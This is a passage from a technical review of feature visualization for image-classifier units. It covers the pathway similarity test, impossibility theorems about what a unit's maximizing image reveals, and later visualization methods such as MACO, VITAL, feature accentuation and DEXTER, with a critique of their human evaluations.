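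Visualizations may also leave out the background. Airplane photographs often share a blue sky, which makes them more similar to one another, so a visualization without sky would be expected to lose some similarity. But leaving things out can also raise the score. Suppose half the variance in each photograph's activations is common to the category and half is specific to the photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.50, while an image with only the common half has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them. With a different-category baseline of 0.30, that image would score about 2. So a visualization that isolated what cat photographs have in common should score higher than a real photograph. To score near 0, it must lack most of what the photographs share or add a lot that they don't contain.

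The correlation also weights every value equally, whether or not it affects the unit. Görgün and colleagues give an example from ResNet-50, in which a unit detects ears. One channel in an earlier block was active on the ears and another on the background, but only the ears were relevant to the unit. A visualization that activated only the first channel would have a lower correlation even though it left out nothing important. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of saliency methods, treats similar activations and functional dependence as separate questions and tests the second with an intervention. Researchers could do the same for feature visualizations by switching off the units that matter most for cat photographs and checking whether the visualization's activation also collapses.

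A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail simply because they are unlike the images the network learned from. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same categories, and NINCO, which has photographs of things outside those categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same category in these collections were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. The researchers conclude that a simple shift in the kind of image can't explain the result, though they acknowledge that visualizations may be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

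This control is weaker than it sounds because both photographs in a pair came from the same new collection and shared whatever was unusual about it, whereas a visualization and a photograph are different kinds of image. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If good drawings also scored near 0, the test would be too strict.

The result is therefore strong evidence that networks process visualizations and photographs differently, but weaker evidence that the visualizations explain nothing. In InceptionV1, standard visualizations of output units produce little of the activity that distinguishes one category's photographs from another's until late in the network. This is a good reason not to treat a visualization as a list of the parts the network detects, but it could still correctly indicate which category the unit detects.

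### Images that pass

Geirhos and colleagues note that natural exemplars pass the test by definition, because the network processes them as photographs. Yet exemplars can mislead people about what causes an activation. The researchers give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. The researchers describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization.

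*Feature Accentuation* applied a version of the test to its own method, which exaggerates features in an existing photograph. The researchers altered 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 categories and compared each result with photographs from the same category other than the original. Ordinary visualizations again had low correlations with photographs in most layers. The exaggerated photographs matched natural ones more closely than natural ones matched each other, which fits the calculation above for an image that emphasizes what a category has in common.

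Part of this success is expected from the method, which penalizes changes to the network's early response, here in mixed3a, so agreement in the early layers is unsurprising. The images also keep a photograph's layout, which helps when responses are compared by position. But starting from a photograph wasn't enough, because without the penalty the images drifted toward something like ordinary visualizations. A very strong penalty gave excellent similarity in early layers but worse similarity in later ones.

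An exaggerated photograph can still mislead viewers. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to activate the "school bus" unit, one of the units the original photograph had inhibited most, the image changed a great deal. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original.

### Responses of other networks to synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues say the results might differ for other networks, and *Feature Accentuation* used InceptionV1 too. Görgün and colleagues provide related evidence from five other networks. They made visualizations of each network's output units and had that same network classify them. The table shows how often the network's top answer was the category the image was supposed to show.

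| Network | 2017 recipe, % correct | MACO, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3 | 29.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5 | 9.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 25.3 | 44.3 |
| ViT-L/32 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

These figures are far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing, but low for images optimized to activate the right unit. In most cases another category's unit was more active. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images. The settings may also have contributed, since Zimmermann and colleagues had found that those tuned for InceptionV1 worked badly on other networks. Synthetic images can be classified more accurately. VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs, reached about 90 percent or more on every network.

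They also compared visualizations and photographs of five dog breeds in the layer just before the output. On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations, the photographs formed five clusters, while the visualizations made with the 2017 recipe all fell on one point away from any photograph. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the size of the gap means little. Still, the late rise in similarity in InceptionV1 may not occur in every network.

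An image doesn't cause these problems just by being synthetic. *CoSy* (2024) reports that, in InceptionV1 and three other networks, photorealistic generated images of a category activated its output unit only slightly more than real photographs did. The difference was well within the normal variation. However, this comparison covers only the final activation, not the processing that produced it.

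Optimization regularly drives units beyond the activations that photographs produce, even when it uses no gradients. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes a search that improved images over 500 generations of 20 images each. For one output unit of CaffeNet, the search reached an activation of 72.42, while the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs reached 40.55. The optimized activation was 1.8 times as high, compared with about ten times for the hidden units of InceptionV1 that Borowski and colleagues studied. The factor may be smaller because the networks and methods differ, and because an output unit has no grid of positions for an optimizer to fill with copies of the same pattern.

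*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) started from a white canvas and optimized it until a model's final representation of it was similar to that of a chosen photograph, although people could see nothing of the photograph's subject in it. The researchers then blended the white canvas, the optimized image and the photograph into one another step by step. Similarity to the photograph's representation didn't change steadily, which suggests that the optimized image isn't just a faint version of the photograph. Blending two photographs of the same thing might also produce uneven changes, so the blends are weaker evidence than the optimized image itself.

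### Hidden units and human predictions

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that differences in how networks process visualizations and photographs may explain why people predict activations less accurately with visualizations. This is plausible, but the pathway test covered output units, while the experiments by Borowski and colleagues used hidden units, so the result may not carry over. If the similarity rose late in the network because those layers were close to the unit being optimized, it would rise much earlier for a unit in mixed4b.

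To test hidden units, researchers would need a substitute for the known category, such as the photographs that activate each unit most. This would work badly for polysemantic units, because the photographs that activate them, such as those of cats and cars, would have little in common. For other units, researchers could check whether people better understand the visualizations of units with higher pathway scores. The human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2023 already cover hundreds of suitable units.

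## What a maximum can and cannot reveal about a unit

A better optimizer or regularizer might produce visualizations that networks process more like photographs. It would still only find where a unit's activation is highest, and a function with a known maximum can behave in almost any way elsewhere. In a series of proofs, Geirhos and colleagues showed that without strong assumptions about a unit, even a perfect visualization guarantees almost no ability to predict the unit's behavior.

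### The formal question

An image is a list of *d* pixel values between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function *f* that turns each image into an activation, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The visualization consists of the images with the lowest and highest activation, together with those two activations:

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max}).$$

A decoder *D* is any rule that turns these into a prediction for every other image. It could be a formula or a person's judgment. Its error is its largest mistake on any image:

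$$\|f-D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty=\sup_x\,\bigl|f(x)-D(\Phi(f))(x)\bigr|.$$

Researchers often say that visualizations help them understand a unit, but "understand" is too vague to prove anything about. Geirhos and colleagues therefore studied prediction, since someone who understands a unit should be able to predict something about its response to a new image.

Their Proposition 1 describes a decoder that always works to some extent. It predicts the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum for every image, so its error is at most

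$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

If a unit's activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, a decoder that always guesses 0.5 is never off by more than 0.3. It uses only the two endpoints of the range and ignores both pictures.

Theorem 1 states that, for many classes of function, no decoder can guarantee an error below half the range. For every decoder and every *f* in the class, the class contains a function *f′* with the same visualization as *f* on which the decoder's error is at least that large.

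Theorem 2 concerns an easier question, whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Again, for every decoder and every non-constant *f*, some *f′* in the class has the same visualization as *f*, and the decoder gives the wrong answer for *f′* on at least one image.

The theorems don't show that a decoder fails on every function, and no theorem could, because a decoder can always output one function that fits the visualization, and that function may happen to be the right one.

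### A peak and a dip

The idea behind the proofs is easiest to see with single-pixel images, where each image is a number *x* from 0 to 1. Suppose two units, *f*₁ and *f*₂, both have their minimum activation of 0 at *x* = 0.2 and their maximum of 1 at *x* = 0.8. Elsewhere, *f*₁ is about 0.01 except for a narrow peak around 0.8, and *f*₂ is about 0.99 except for a narrow dip around 0.2. The two units have identical visualizations, even though *f*₁ is almost always inactive and *f*₂ is almost always active.

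At *x* = 0.5, the activations are 0.01 and 0.99, so a guess of 0.5 is off by 0.49 for both units. Any other guess *g* is closer to one activation only by being further from the other, because

$$|f_1(x)-g|+|g-f_2(x)|\;\ge\;|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|=0.98,$$

and at least one of the two errors must therefore be 0.49 or more. The decoder can't adjust its guess to the unit because it receives the same information about both. Theorem 2 follows in the same way. The right answer at 0.5 is "closer to the minimum" for *f*₁ and "closer to the maximum" for *f*₂, and the decoder has to give the same answer for both.

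To prove a theorem for a narrower class, it is enough to find two such functions within the class. Geirhos and colleagues mostly used a gentler pair. One function stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme points and then climbs steadily to the maximum. The other climbs steadily to the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At that point they differ by the full range, so the error is exactly half of it. Neither function ever decreases, and both consist of straight pieces, so the same pair covers monotonic and piecewise affine functions. It covers neural networks as well, since a large enough network can compute any such function exactly. (The flat stretches mean that many points tie for the minimum or maximum, and the proof lets the visualization show any of them. The peak and the dip avoid ties, which is why they give 0.49 instead of 0.5.)

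### Which assumptions help

The table shows what a visualization can guarantee if the viewer already knows something about the unit.

| Known about the unit | Can the viewer predict its activation, at least roughly? | Can the viewer tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
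| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate *L* | No | Only for small *L* |
| Piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) | No | No |
| Monotonic (brightening pixels never lowers it, or never raises it) | No | No |
| Convex (never above the straight line between two of its values) | No | No |
| Affine (a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant), several pixels | No | No |
| Affine, one pixel | Yes, exactly | Yes |
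| Constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

The third row doesn't show what happens with networks trained on actual photographs. Geirhos and colleagues count a network as trained if it is the best possible fit to some set of data, and the data can be anything. For any network with outputs between 0 and 1, one can invent data that it fits best by labeling each random image "yes" with a probability equal to the network's output for that image. Every such network therefore counts as trained.

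Geirhos and colleagues proved only that the error for convex functions can reach a quarter of the range. They compared a straight line with a function that stays flat until halfway and then rises. If the bend instead comes just before the maximum, the two functions differ by almost the full range at the bend, so convexity barely reduces the worst possible error.

The rate *L* is called a Lipschitz constant. It limits how much the activation can differ between two images:

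$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_\infty,$$

where the distance on the right is the largest difference in any single pixel. Suppose that an image has one pixel and the activation is 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. If *L* is 1, the function must be a straight line. If *L* is 1.2, it can't leave a band 0.2 wide around that line, so a guess in the middle of the band is never off by more than 0.1. If *L* is 2, the function has time to stay at 0 until halfway and still reach 1, and the error can again be 0.5. The table says that even a small *L* doesn't guarantee a good prediction, because the extreme points may not lie at opposite ends of the scale, and the activation is less constrained beyond them.

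Ordinary networks are far less smooth than this. With *L* = 2, changing every pixel by up to 4/255 could change the activation by at most about 0.03. In ordinary networks, adversarial changes this small can move a category's probability from near 0 to near 1. Adversarial training makes networks smoother, but not smooth enough for a guarantee, as the successful manipulation of a robust ResNet-50 showed.

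A constant function is a safe case because its minimum and maximum are equal. An affine function of one pixel is safe because two points determine a straight line. With two pixels, this no longer works. Take these units:

$$f_1=0.98\,x_1+0.02\,(1-x_2),\qquad f_2=0.02\,x_1+0.98\,(1-x_2).$$

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, and their minimum of 0 in the opposite case. If both pixels are bright, *f*₁ is 0.98 and *f*₂ is 0.02. In the maximizing picture, both pixels raise the activation, as the argument in *Zoom In* requires, but the picture doesn't show which one matters more. Similarly, a picture of a bird on a branch could come from a unit that responds strongly to birds and barely to branches, or the reverse.

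This result depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the optimizer instead limits the overall size of the pixel values, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, a unit $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ has its maximum at

$$x_{\max}=\rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad f_{\max}=b+\rho\|w\|,\qquad f_{\min}=b-\rho\|w\|.$$

The picture now shows the relative sizes of all the weights, and the two activations provide everything else. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could help in a similar way, so a regularizer can make a visualization more informative about some units.

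### Why people can still predict activations

In Borowski and colleagues' first laboratory experiment, people who saw visualizations chose the right photograph in 82 percent of trials. This result is consistent with Theorem 2, which only rules out a rule that is right about every unit in a class. A rule could still work very well on particular units, including all the units that a person will ever see.

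Suppose a participant sees a dog's head in a unit's visualization and predicts that photographs of dogs will activate the unit. This rule works if the unit responds to photographs of what its visualization shows, but fails for a unit like the altered one, whose visualization showed a donut even though it responded to feathers. InceptionV1 seems to have many more units of the first kind than of the second. The experiment was also easier than the task in the theorem because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's ranking.

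Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer who does better than chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others, which is true if the functions are unrestricted. Someone who correctly predicts low activations almost everywhere for the unit with the peak would be wrong almost everywhere about the unit with the dip. The 82 percent result still stands, because the units on which people would do badly may be rare or absent in trained networks.

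Geirhos and colleagues also say they know of no way to tell in advance which kind of unit one is looking at. The experiment therefore supports moderate confidence about a randomly chosen unit of InceptionV1, but much less about a particular unit or a network that differs from those tested.

### Does the theorem apply to trained networks?

The most obvious objection is that the theorem measures the worst error over all possible images, most of which are noise, so a decoder could be right about every photograph and still count as a failure. Geirhos and colleagues reply that they could prove the same results for average errors, with different constants, because the measures of error are equivalent. This equivalence holds for lists of numbers of a fixed length but not for functions, since a narrow spike can have a large maximum and a tiny average.

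Even so, their conclusion holds for average errors if the viewer knows nothing about the unit. The functions with the peak and the dip differ by about 0.98 almost everywhere, so every decoder has an average error of nearly 0.49 on at least one of them. The average error can be lower if the unit is known to belong to a narrower class of functions. For example, a convex function of one pixel that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 always lies between 0 and *x*. Guessing *x*/2 therefore gives an average error of at most 0.25, although the worst error can still be almost 0.5.

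The theorem also assumes that the optimizer finds the true minimum and maximum. This makes the negative result stronger, because real optimizers may stop at a local maximum, which gives the viewer less information. Researchers usually look at more than two images, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to a unit's top five or ten photographs. The theorem doesn't cover someone who also studies the network's weights, which completely determine a unit's behavior.

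The most important objection is that training might produce only units that behave sensibly. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn. That is true of functions of one pixel, but it doesn't show that training on millions of photographs would produce a unit that looks like a dog detector but responds to something else. They acknowledge that this may depend on the training data.

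Some evidence comes from studies of how trained units behave below their highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each photograph in ImageNet's validation set. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a unit most (the top 0.2 percent) accounted for only 1.5 percent of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31 percent. Each of the top photographs matters more than an average one, but most of what a unit does happens elsewhere. (The total counts helpful and harmful effects alike, so some of it may be noise.)

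The highest activations are a good guide to some units but not to others. Oikarinen and Weng describe one unit that responds to birds over much of its range, with different kinds of bird at different levels. Another responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to doglike animals at lower ones, so even a perfect picture of its maximum might show only skiing.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations into several ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of labeled concepts that best matched the image regions where the unit's activation fell in that range. Different ranges often matched different concepts, so the usual explanation, based only on the highest activations, was incomplete.

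Neither study tested synthetic visualizations, and neither found anything as extreme as the peak and the dip. But they show that ordinary training produces some units whose strongest responses are a poor guide to their weaker ones. This is a milder form of the problem in the theorem, and it is consistent with the sharp drop in people's accuracy when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme query images.

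### More linear units

The proofs suggest that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using the human scores that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2023. For each unit, they started the optimizer from each of the 20 photographs that activated the unit most and ran it for 512 steps. They measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. For an affine function, this angle would be zero, because the gradient always points in the same direction.

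Units with smaller angles at the start of the optimization had higher interpretability scores (rank correlation −0.36, p = .001). The correlation weakened as the researchers included more steps. A second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, did not correlate significantly with the scores (0.02, p = .86).

This is weak support for linearity as a remedy, and Geirhos and colleagues call it very preliminary. They tried two measures and many path lengths, so the strongest correlation probably overstates the relationship. The correlation doesn't strictly follow from the theorem either, because affine functions of several pixels are among the classes without a guarantee. Still, the correlation fits the finding that people did better with visualizations of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is smoother than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training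 networks to be more linear and checking whether people then find them easier to interpret, which would be a much better test than a correlation.

### Later theory

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, found the same pattern for explanations of single decisions, mostly with tabular data in mind. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the decision, measured by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

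One of their examples concerns the gradient, which many explanation methods use. If a function is linear, its value and gradient at one point determine it completely. But if the function may also have tiny, steep wiggles around the straight line, the gradient at a point describes only the wiggle there and is no longer informative. Limiting the gradient alone doesn't fix this, but limiting both the gradient and how quickly it changes does.

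Günther and colleagues also show that the explanation can be given more information instead of restricting the function further. For any function whose gradient stays below a fixed limit, the gradient at a point is informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes slowly nearby. A comparable improvement to feature visualization would be a picture with a guarantee about how quickly the activation falls as the picture changes.

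A more hopeful result abandons the maximum altogether. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied methods that choose a description of a unit from a fixed list of concepts. These methods measure how well each concept matches the unit's activations on a sample of images. If the images are a random sample, the measured match is probably close to the true one for every concept on the list. When the match is simply the share of images on which the concept and the unit agree, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

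$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where |*C*| is the number of concepts and *n* the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.01. The chosen concept is then at most about two percentage points worse than the best one on the list.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because it concerns average agreement on images like those in the sample, not the error on every possible image. It also uses activations from across the unit's range, which a visualization leaves out.

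Even with this guarantee, the best concept on the list may describe the unit poorly. Agreement is also misleading for units that are rarely active. If a unit is strongly active on 5 percent of images, a concept that never appears agrees with it 95 percent of the time. Precision, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept, is more useful. But only strongly activating images count towards *n*, so with 2,500 of them the error grows to nearly five percentage points.

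The same mathematics, with |*C*| equal to 1, could be used to check a single hypothesis suggested by a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for suggesting hypotheses, not for confirming them. If a picture suggests that a unit detects fur, someone could randomly choose 1,000 of the photographs that activate the unit above some threshold and count how many show fur. The share in the sample would be within about four percentage points of the true share, with 95 percent confidence, even if the picture was misleading.

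## Visualization methods proposed as improvements

No picture of a unit's maximum can guarantee correct predictions, but a better picture might still help people predict how units in trained networks behave. Researchers have proposed many changes to the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Its pictures often look like noise on newer networks, repeat one pattern and omit others, produce unusual activity inside the network, or look unnatural. Each change limits which images the optimizer can produce. The limits usually come from photographs, or from a model trained on photographs, so they add information that doesn't come from the unit.

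### Noise on deep networks and transformers

Fel and colleagues traced the noise to the image's frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong its stripes are) and a phase (where its crests fall). For a single row of *N* pixels,

$$x(p)=\sum_k r_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k p}{N}+\varphi_k\right),$$

where $r_k$ is the magnitude of wave *k* and $\varphi_k$ its phase. Photographs have little energy in the finest waves. When Fel and colleagues visualized a vision transformer's output units with the 2017 recipe, the pictures had far more. The recipe favors broad waves, but it still lets the optimizer make fine ones as strong as it needs to.

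Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), removes that freedom:

1. Average the magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. These averages stay fixed.
2. Choose random phases and convert the waves into an image.
3. Add a little noise, cut out a random crop (about a quarter of the image on average) and feed it to the network.
4. Calculate how the activation would change with each phase, adjust the phases, and repeat for 256 steps.

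In symbols,

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal F(x)|,$$

where $\mathcal F$ converts an image into waves and τ is the random noise and crop. The optimizer can still draw shapes, because people recognize objects mainly from the phases. An edge, for instance, appears where the crests of many waves line up. Fixed magnitudes also fix the image's overall contrast, so the optimizer can't raise the activation just by making everything more intense.

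MACO doesn't control what appears in the picture or how often. It rules out an exactly regular tiling, which would need all its energy in a few waves, but it allows looser repetition. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures highly repetitive on both ResNet-50 and a transformer. The pictures can also contain irrelevant content. ResNet-50 classified one MACO picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. The constraint can also hide a pattern that a unit does respond to, such as a fine, regular mesh. MACO can't fill the image with a strong mesh, because photographs on average don't contain one.

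Other classifiers recognize MACO's pictures more often than those made with the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues tested six other networks on pictures of a ResNet's output units. The networks correctly classified 82 to 97 percent of the MACO pictures and 20 to 64 percent of those made with the 2017 method. For pictures of a vision transformer's output units, the ranges were 48 to 84 percent and 25 to 62 percent. This suggests that MACO relies less on the peculiarities of one network. However, other networks would also fail to recognize a picture that accurately showed such a peculiarity.

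Pictures of transformer units may look worse partly because of the visualization method. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) optimized frequencies without fixing their magnitudes, and got more abstract and diffuse pictures from a transformer than from three convolutional networks. They attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, but the excess of high frequencies that Fel and colleagues found could also contribute.

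### Repetition and missing variety

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, doesn't maximize the unit's activation at all. It looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real photographs. For each channel, the program sorts the values at all *P* positions from largest to smallest, for the new image and for 50 reference images. It then reduces the difference

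$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{\text{channels}}\frac1P\sum_{k=1}^{P}\bigl(h_{(k)}(x)-\bar h_{(k)}\bigr)^2,$$

where $h_{(k)}(x)$ is the *k*-th largest value for the new image and $\bar h_{(k)}$ the average *k*-th largest value for the references.

Suppose a channel detects snouts and has four positions, with sorted values of 8, 2, 0 and 0 for photographs of dogs. An image tiled with snouts would give 8, 8, 8 and 8, for a difference of (0 + 36 + 64 + 64)/4 = 41. An image with one snout would give a difference of zero wherever the snout was. The method therefore discourages repetition but does little to constrain where features appear. Görgün and colleagues report that it had trouble with complex objects such as ambulances and got local details wrong in an image of a Persian cat.

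For a hidden unit, the references are the small image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. The patches may include grass or sky unrelated to the unit, so the program multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response.

For an output unit, VITAL's references are random training photographs of the unit's category, and the standard version leaves out the relevance weights, so the unit itself plays no part in the calculation. If someone rewired ResNet-50's "tiger" unit to respond to pizza, VITAL would still produce the same picture of a tiger. Its picture of an output unit is therefore better evidence about how earlier layers represent the category than about the unit. When Görgün and colleagues added the weights, a picture of an agaric showed only the mushroom's cap and the color of its spores. They describe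 this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network.

In one check, they added 20 photographs from outside the category to the references, which showed how easily unrelated content can enter the resulting pictures. ResNet-50 still classified 99.9 percent of the pictures correctly, but a separate CLIP model recognized only 47 percent, down from 67 percent. The network's own classification is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture contains unrelated content.

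VITAL can also make several pictures of one unit, as *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* was already designed to do. It sorts 1,000 patches into clusters and makes a picture from each cluster. For one ResNet-50 channel, the pictures showed a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bulbul (a songbird). This is a sensible way to treat polysemantic units, but the clustering finds the different meanings before any optimization begins, so a viewer could look at the clusters of patches instead.

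Görgün and colleagues estimated, for 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, the probability that a visualization would activate a unit more than one of the unit's top 50 photographs did. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the 2017 recipe and 0.26 for MACO. Oddly, the 2017 recipe and MACO usually produced weaker activations than the photographs, although both are designed to maximize activation and visualizations of InceptionV1 had produced activations about ten times as strong as photographs did. The optimization may have worked badly with these settings, in which case VITAL's lead would be little evidence of how it compares with the other methods at their best.

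### Processing unlike that of photographs

*Feature accentuation* starts from a photograph $x_0$ and penalizes changes in the network's early response to it:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[a(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\lVert h(\tau(x))-h(\tau(x_0))\rVert\bigr].$$

Here *h* stands for all the activations in an early layer, and τ applies the same random crop to both images. The weight λ sets how closely the result must follow the photograph.

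The penalty applies to an early layer because a penalty on pixels lets the optimizer cover the background with faint patterns. An image with stripes of two nearly identical grays is closer in pixel distance to a uniform image of either shade than the two uniform images are to each other. But people notice the stripes and can hardly tell the uniform images apart, and a network's early edge detectors respond to the stripes too. A penalty on an early layer therefore confines most changes to the relevant object.

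The penalty also helped the method do well on the pathway test. For MACO, the closest measure is the distance in a network's intermediate layers between a visualization and photographs of the same category. For one transformer, this distance fell from 1,817 with the 2017 recipe to 1,097 with MACO. Fel and colleagues don't give the distance between photographs themselves, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between visualizations and photographs remains.

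*Feature Accentuation* includes a randomization check like those used for saliency maps. As the researchers replaced more of the network's weights with random numbers, the altered photographs first drifted toward seemingly random targets and then stopped changing. The method can also show why a network made a mistake. In an archery photograph that the network classified as a chainsaw, the orange-tipped arrows turned into something like a handle and their gray shafts into a blade.

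The amount of change is hard to interpret, though. A photograph that already shows the unit's preferred pattern hardly changes, while an unrelated one changes a lot. In one example, an iguana gained features of a school bus. The researchers recommend hiding regions that matter little to the unit compared with those in a large set of photographs. This helps only if the heatmap used to identify those regions is accurate.

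### Realistic images from generators

Diffusion models, which turn noise into realistic images in many small steps, address the problem of unnatural pictures more directly. *DiG-IN* (2023) starts from a photograph and guides a diffusion model to produce two versions, one that raises a chosen unit's activation and one that lowers it, so the viewer can compare them and see what changed.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search over sentences instead of pixels:

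1. BERT, a language model, fills in the blank words of a sentence. A short list of adjustable numbers placed before the sentence influences its choice.
2. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draws a picture from the sentence.
3. The classifier processes the picture, and the program works backwards through Stable Diffusion to find how the adjustable numbers affect the unit's activation.
4. The program changes those numbers and repeats. All the models involved stay fixed.

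The signal that reaches the numbers by this route is very weak, so the program also trains BERT's choices toward the words that have activated the unit most, on average, so far. The method produces a realistic picture and a written description, but it can only find things that a short phrase can describe and Stable Diffusion can draw.

To test DEXTER, the researchers made 100 images for each of 30 categories and counted how many activated the target. In the 15 categories where the relevant features belonged to the object itself, DEXTER averaged 87.9, while prompting Stable Diffusion with just the category's name averaged 86.4. Evidently, a generator that has learned what tigers look like can produce images that activate a "tiger" unit with almost no information from the classifier. In the other 15 categories, where the relevant features were spurious, DEXTER averaged 63.0 and the name-only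 prompt 43.1. This result is more useful, since the category's name doesn't reveal such features. But the scores varied so much between categories that the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points if one treats the two sets of scores as independent.

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) arranges compressed codes for images according to the activations they produce in brain regions or network units. Changing a code directly yields a realistic image without step-by-step optimization. Zhao and Wang report more realistic images and better control of activations than a recent competing method. Neither result measures whether a person who sees the images can predict the unit's response to a new photograph.

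### The price of realism

Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off between activation and realism by removing parts of MACO. Removing the random crops and noise raised the activation of output units from about 5 to 11.7, but it also increased the images' distance from photographs on a standard measure from 208 to 325. The 2017 recipe showed the same pattern. Lower activation isn't a defect in itself, because photographs don't produce extreme activations either. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for the face area in a model that predicts brain activity. The model predicted a response to these images about four times as large as its predicted response to a photograph of a face, and the researchers regard the images as adversarial super-stimuli, not typical examples.

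A realistic picture can mislead in a different way, by including whatever usually accompanies the thing that the unit detects. Suppose that an optimizer maximizes

$$a(x)+\lambda\log p(x),$$

where *p* measures how common an image is among photographs, and that birds appear with a branch four times as often as without one. Adding a branch raises log *p* by log 4, or about 1.39. The optimizer will therefore add a branch unless this lowers the activation by more than 1.39λ, even if the unit doesn't respond to branches at all. The larger λ is, the more the picture depends on what is common in photographs.

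A generator trained on photographs has learned that birds and branches go together, which undermines the main argument for optimization, that it can separate the two when exemplars can't always do so. Weaker constraints such as MACO's avoid most of this problem because average magnitudes contain no information about birds or branches. VITAL's relevance weights and *DiG-IN*'s paired images also reduce it. Anything that stays the same across a pair can't explain the change in activation, although the generator may still add a branch along with a bird.

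Carnemolla and colleagues checked for bias from the generator by starting the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for a tiger unit, and found that the search recovered. This doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion adds irrelevant scenery to the final picture. Removing one element at a time from the picture and measuring the activation again would be a better check.

### Have any of them beaten photographs?

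None of these methods has been shown to beat natural exemplars at predicting which ordinary photographs activate a unit. Most of the human studies didn't compare the methods with exemplars.

| Method | People | Task | Compared with | Exemplars as a competing explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 174 | Choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph | 2017 recipe, no visualization | No |
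| VITAL | 58 | Rate pictures against a word or photographs, or describe them | MACO, DeepInversion | No |
| VITAL | 42 | Choose between partly covered copies | 2017 recipe, MACO, DeepInversion | No |
| DEXTER | 100 | Judge how pictures resemble the regions a classifier relies on | DiffExplainer | No |
| Feature accentuation | 298 | Choose between two image regions | Top exemplar, no explanation | Yes |

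(DeepInversion also matches statistics of photographs, and DiffExplainer is an earlier method based on diffusion.)

The MACO study is the best evidence of an improvement over the 2017 method. It gives less support to the claim that MACO is especially useful for deeper networks, because a statistical model that let the benefit vary across the three networks fit no better than one that assumed the same benefit for all three.

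The evidence for VITAL is weaker than its scores suggest. In the 58-person study, one task asked how well a picture of a hidden unit matched photographs that activated it strongly. VITAL builds its pictures to resemble such photographs, so a good rating doesn't show that people can predict anything from them. Participants also described pictures of output units in their own words, and their descriptions came closer to the right category with VITAL than with the other methods. This is a fairer test of readability, but VITAL doesn't use the output unit to make the picture. In the smaller study, VITAL scored 95 percent on hidden units and MACO scored 89 percent, which is consistent with 126 answers per method. VITAL's lead would then be eight answers, which is not quite significant even if all the answers are independent.

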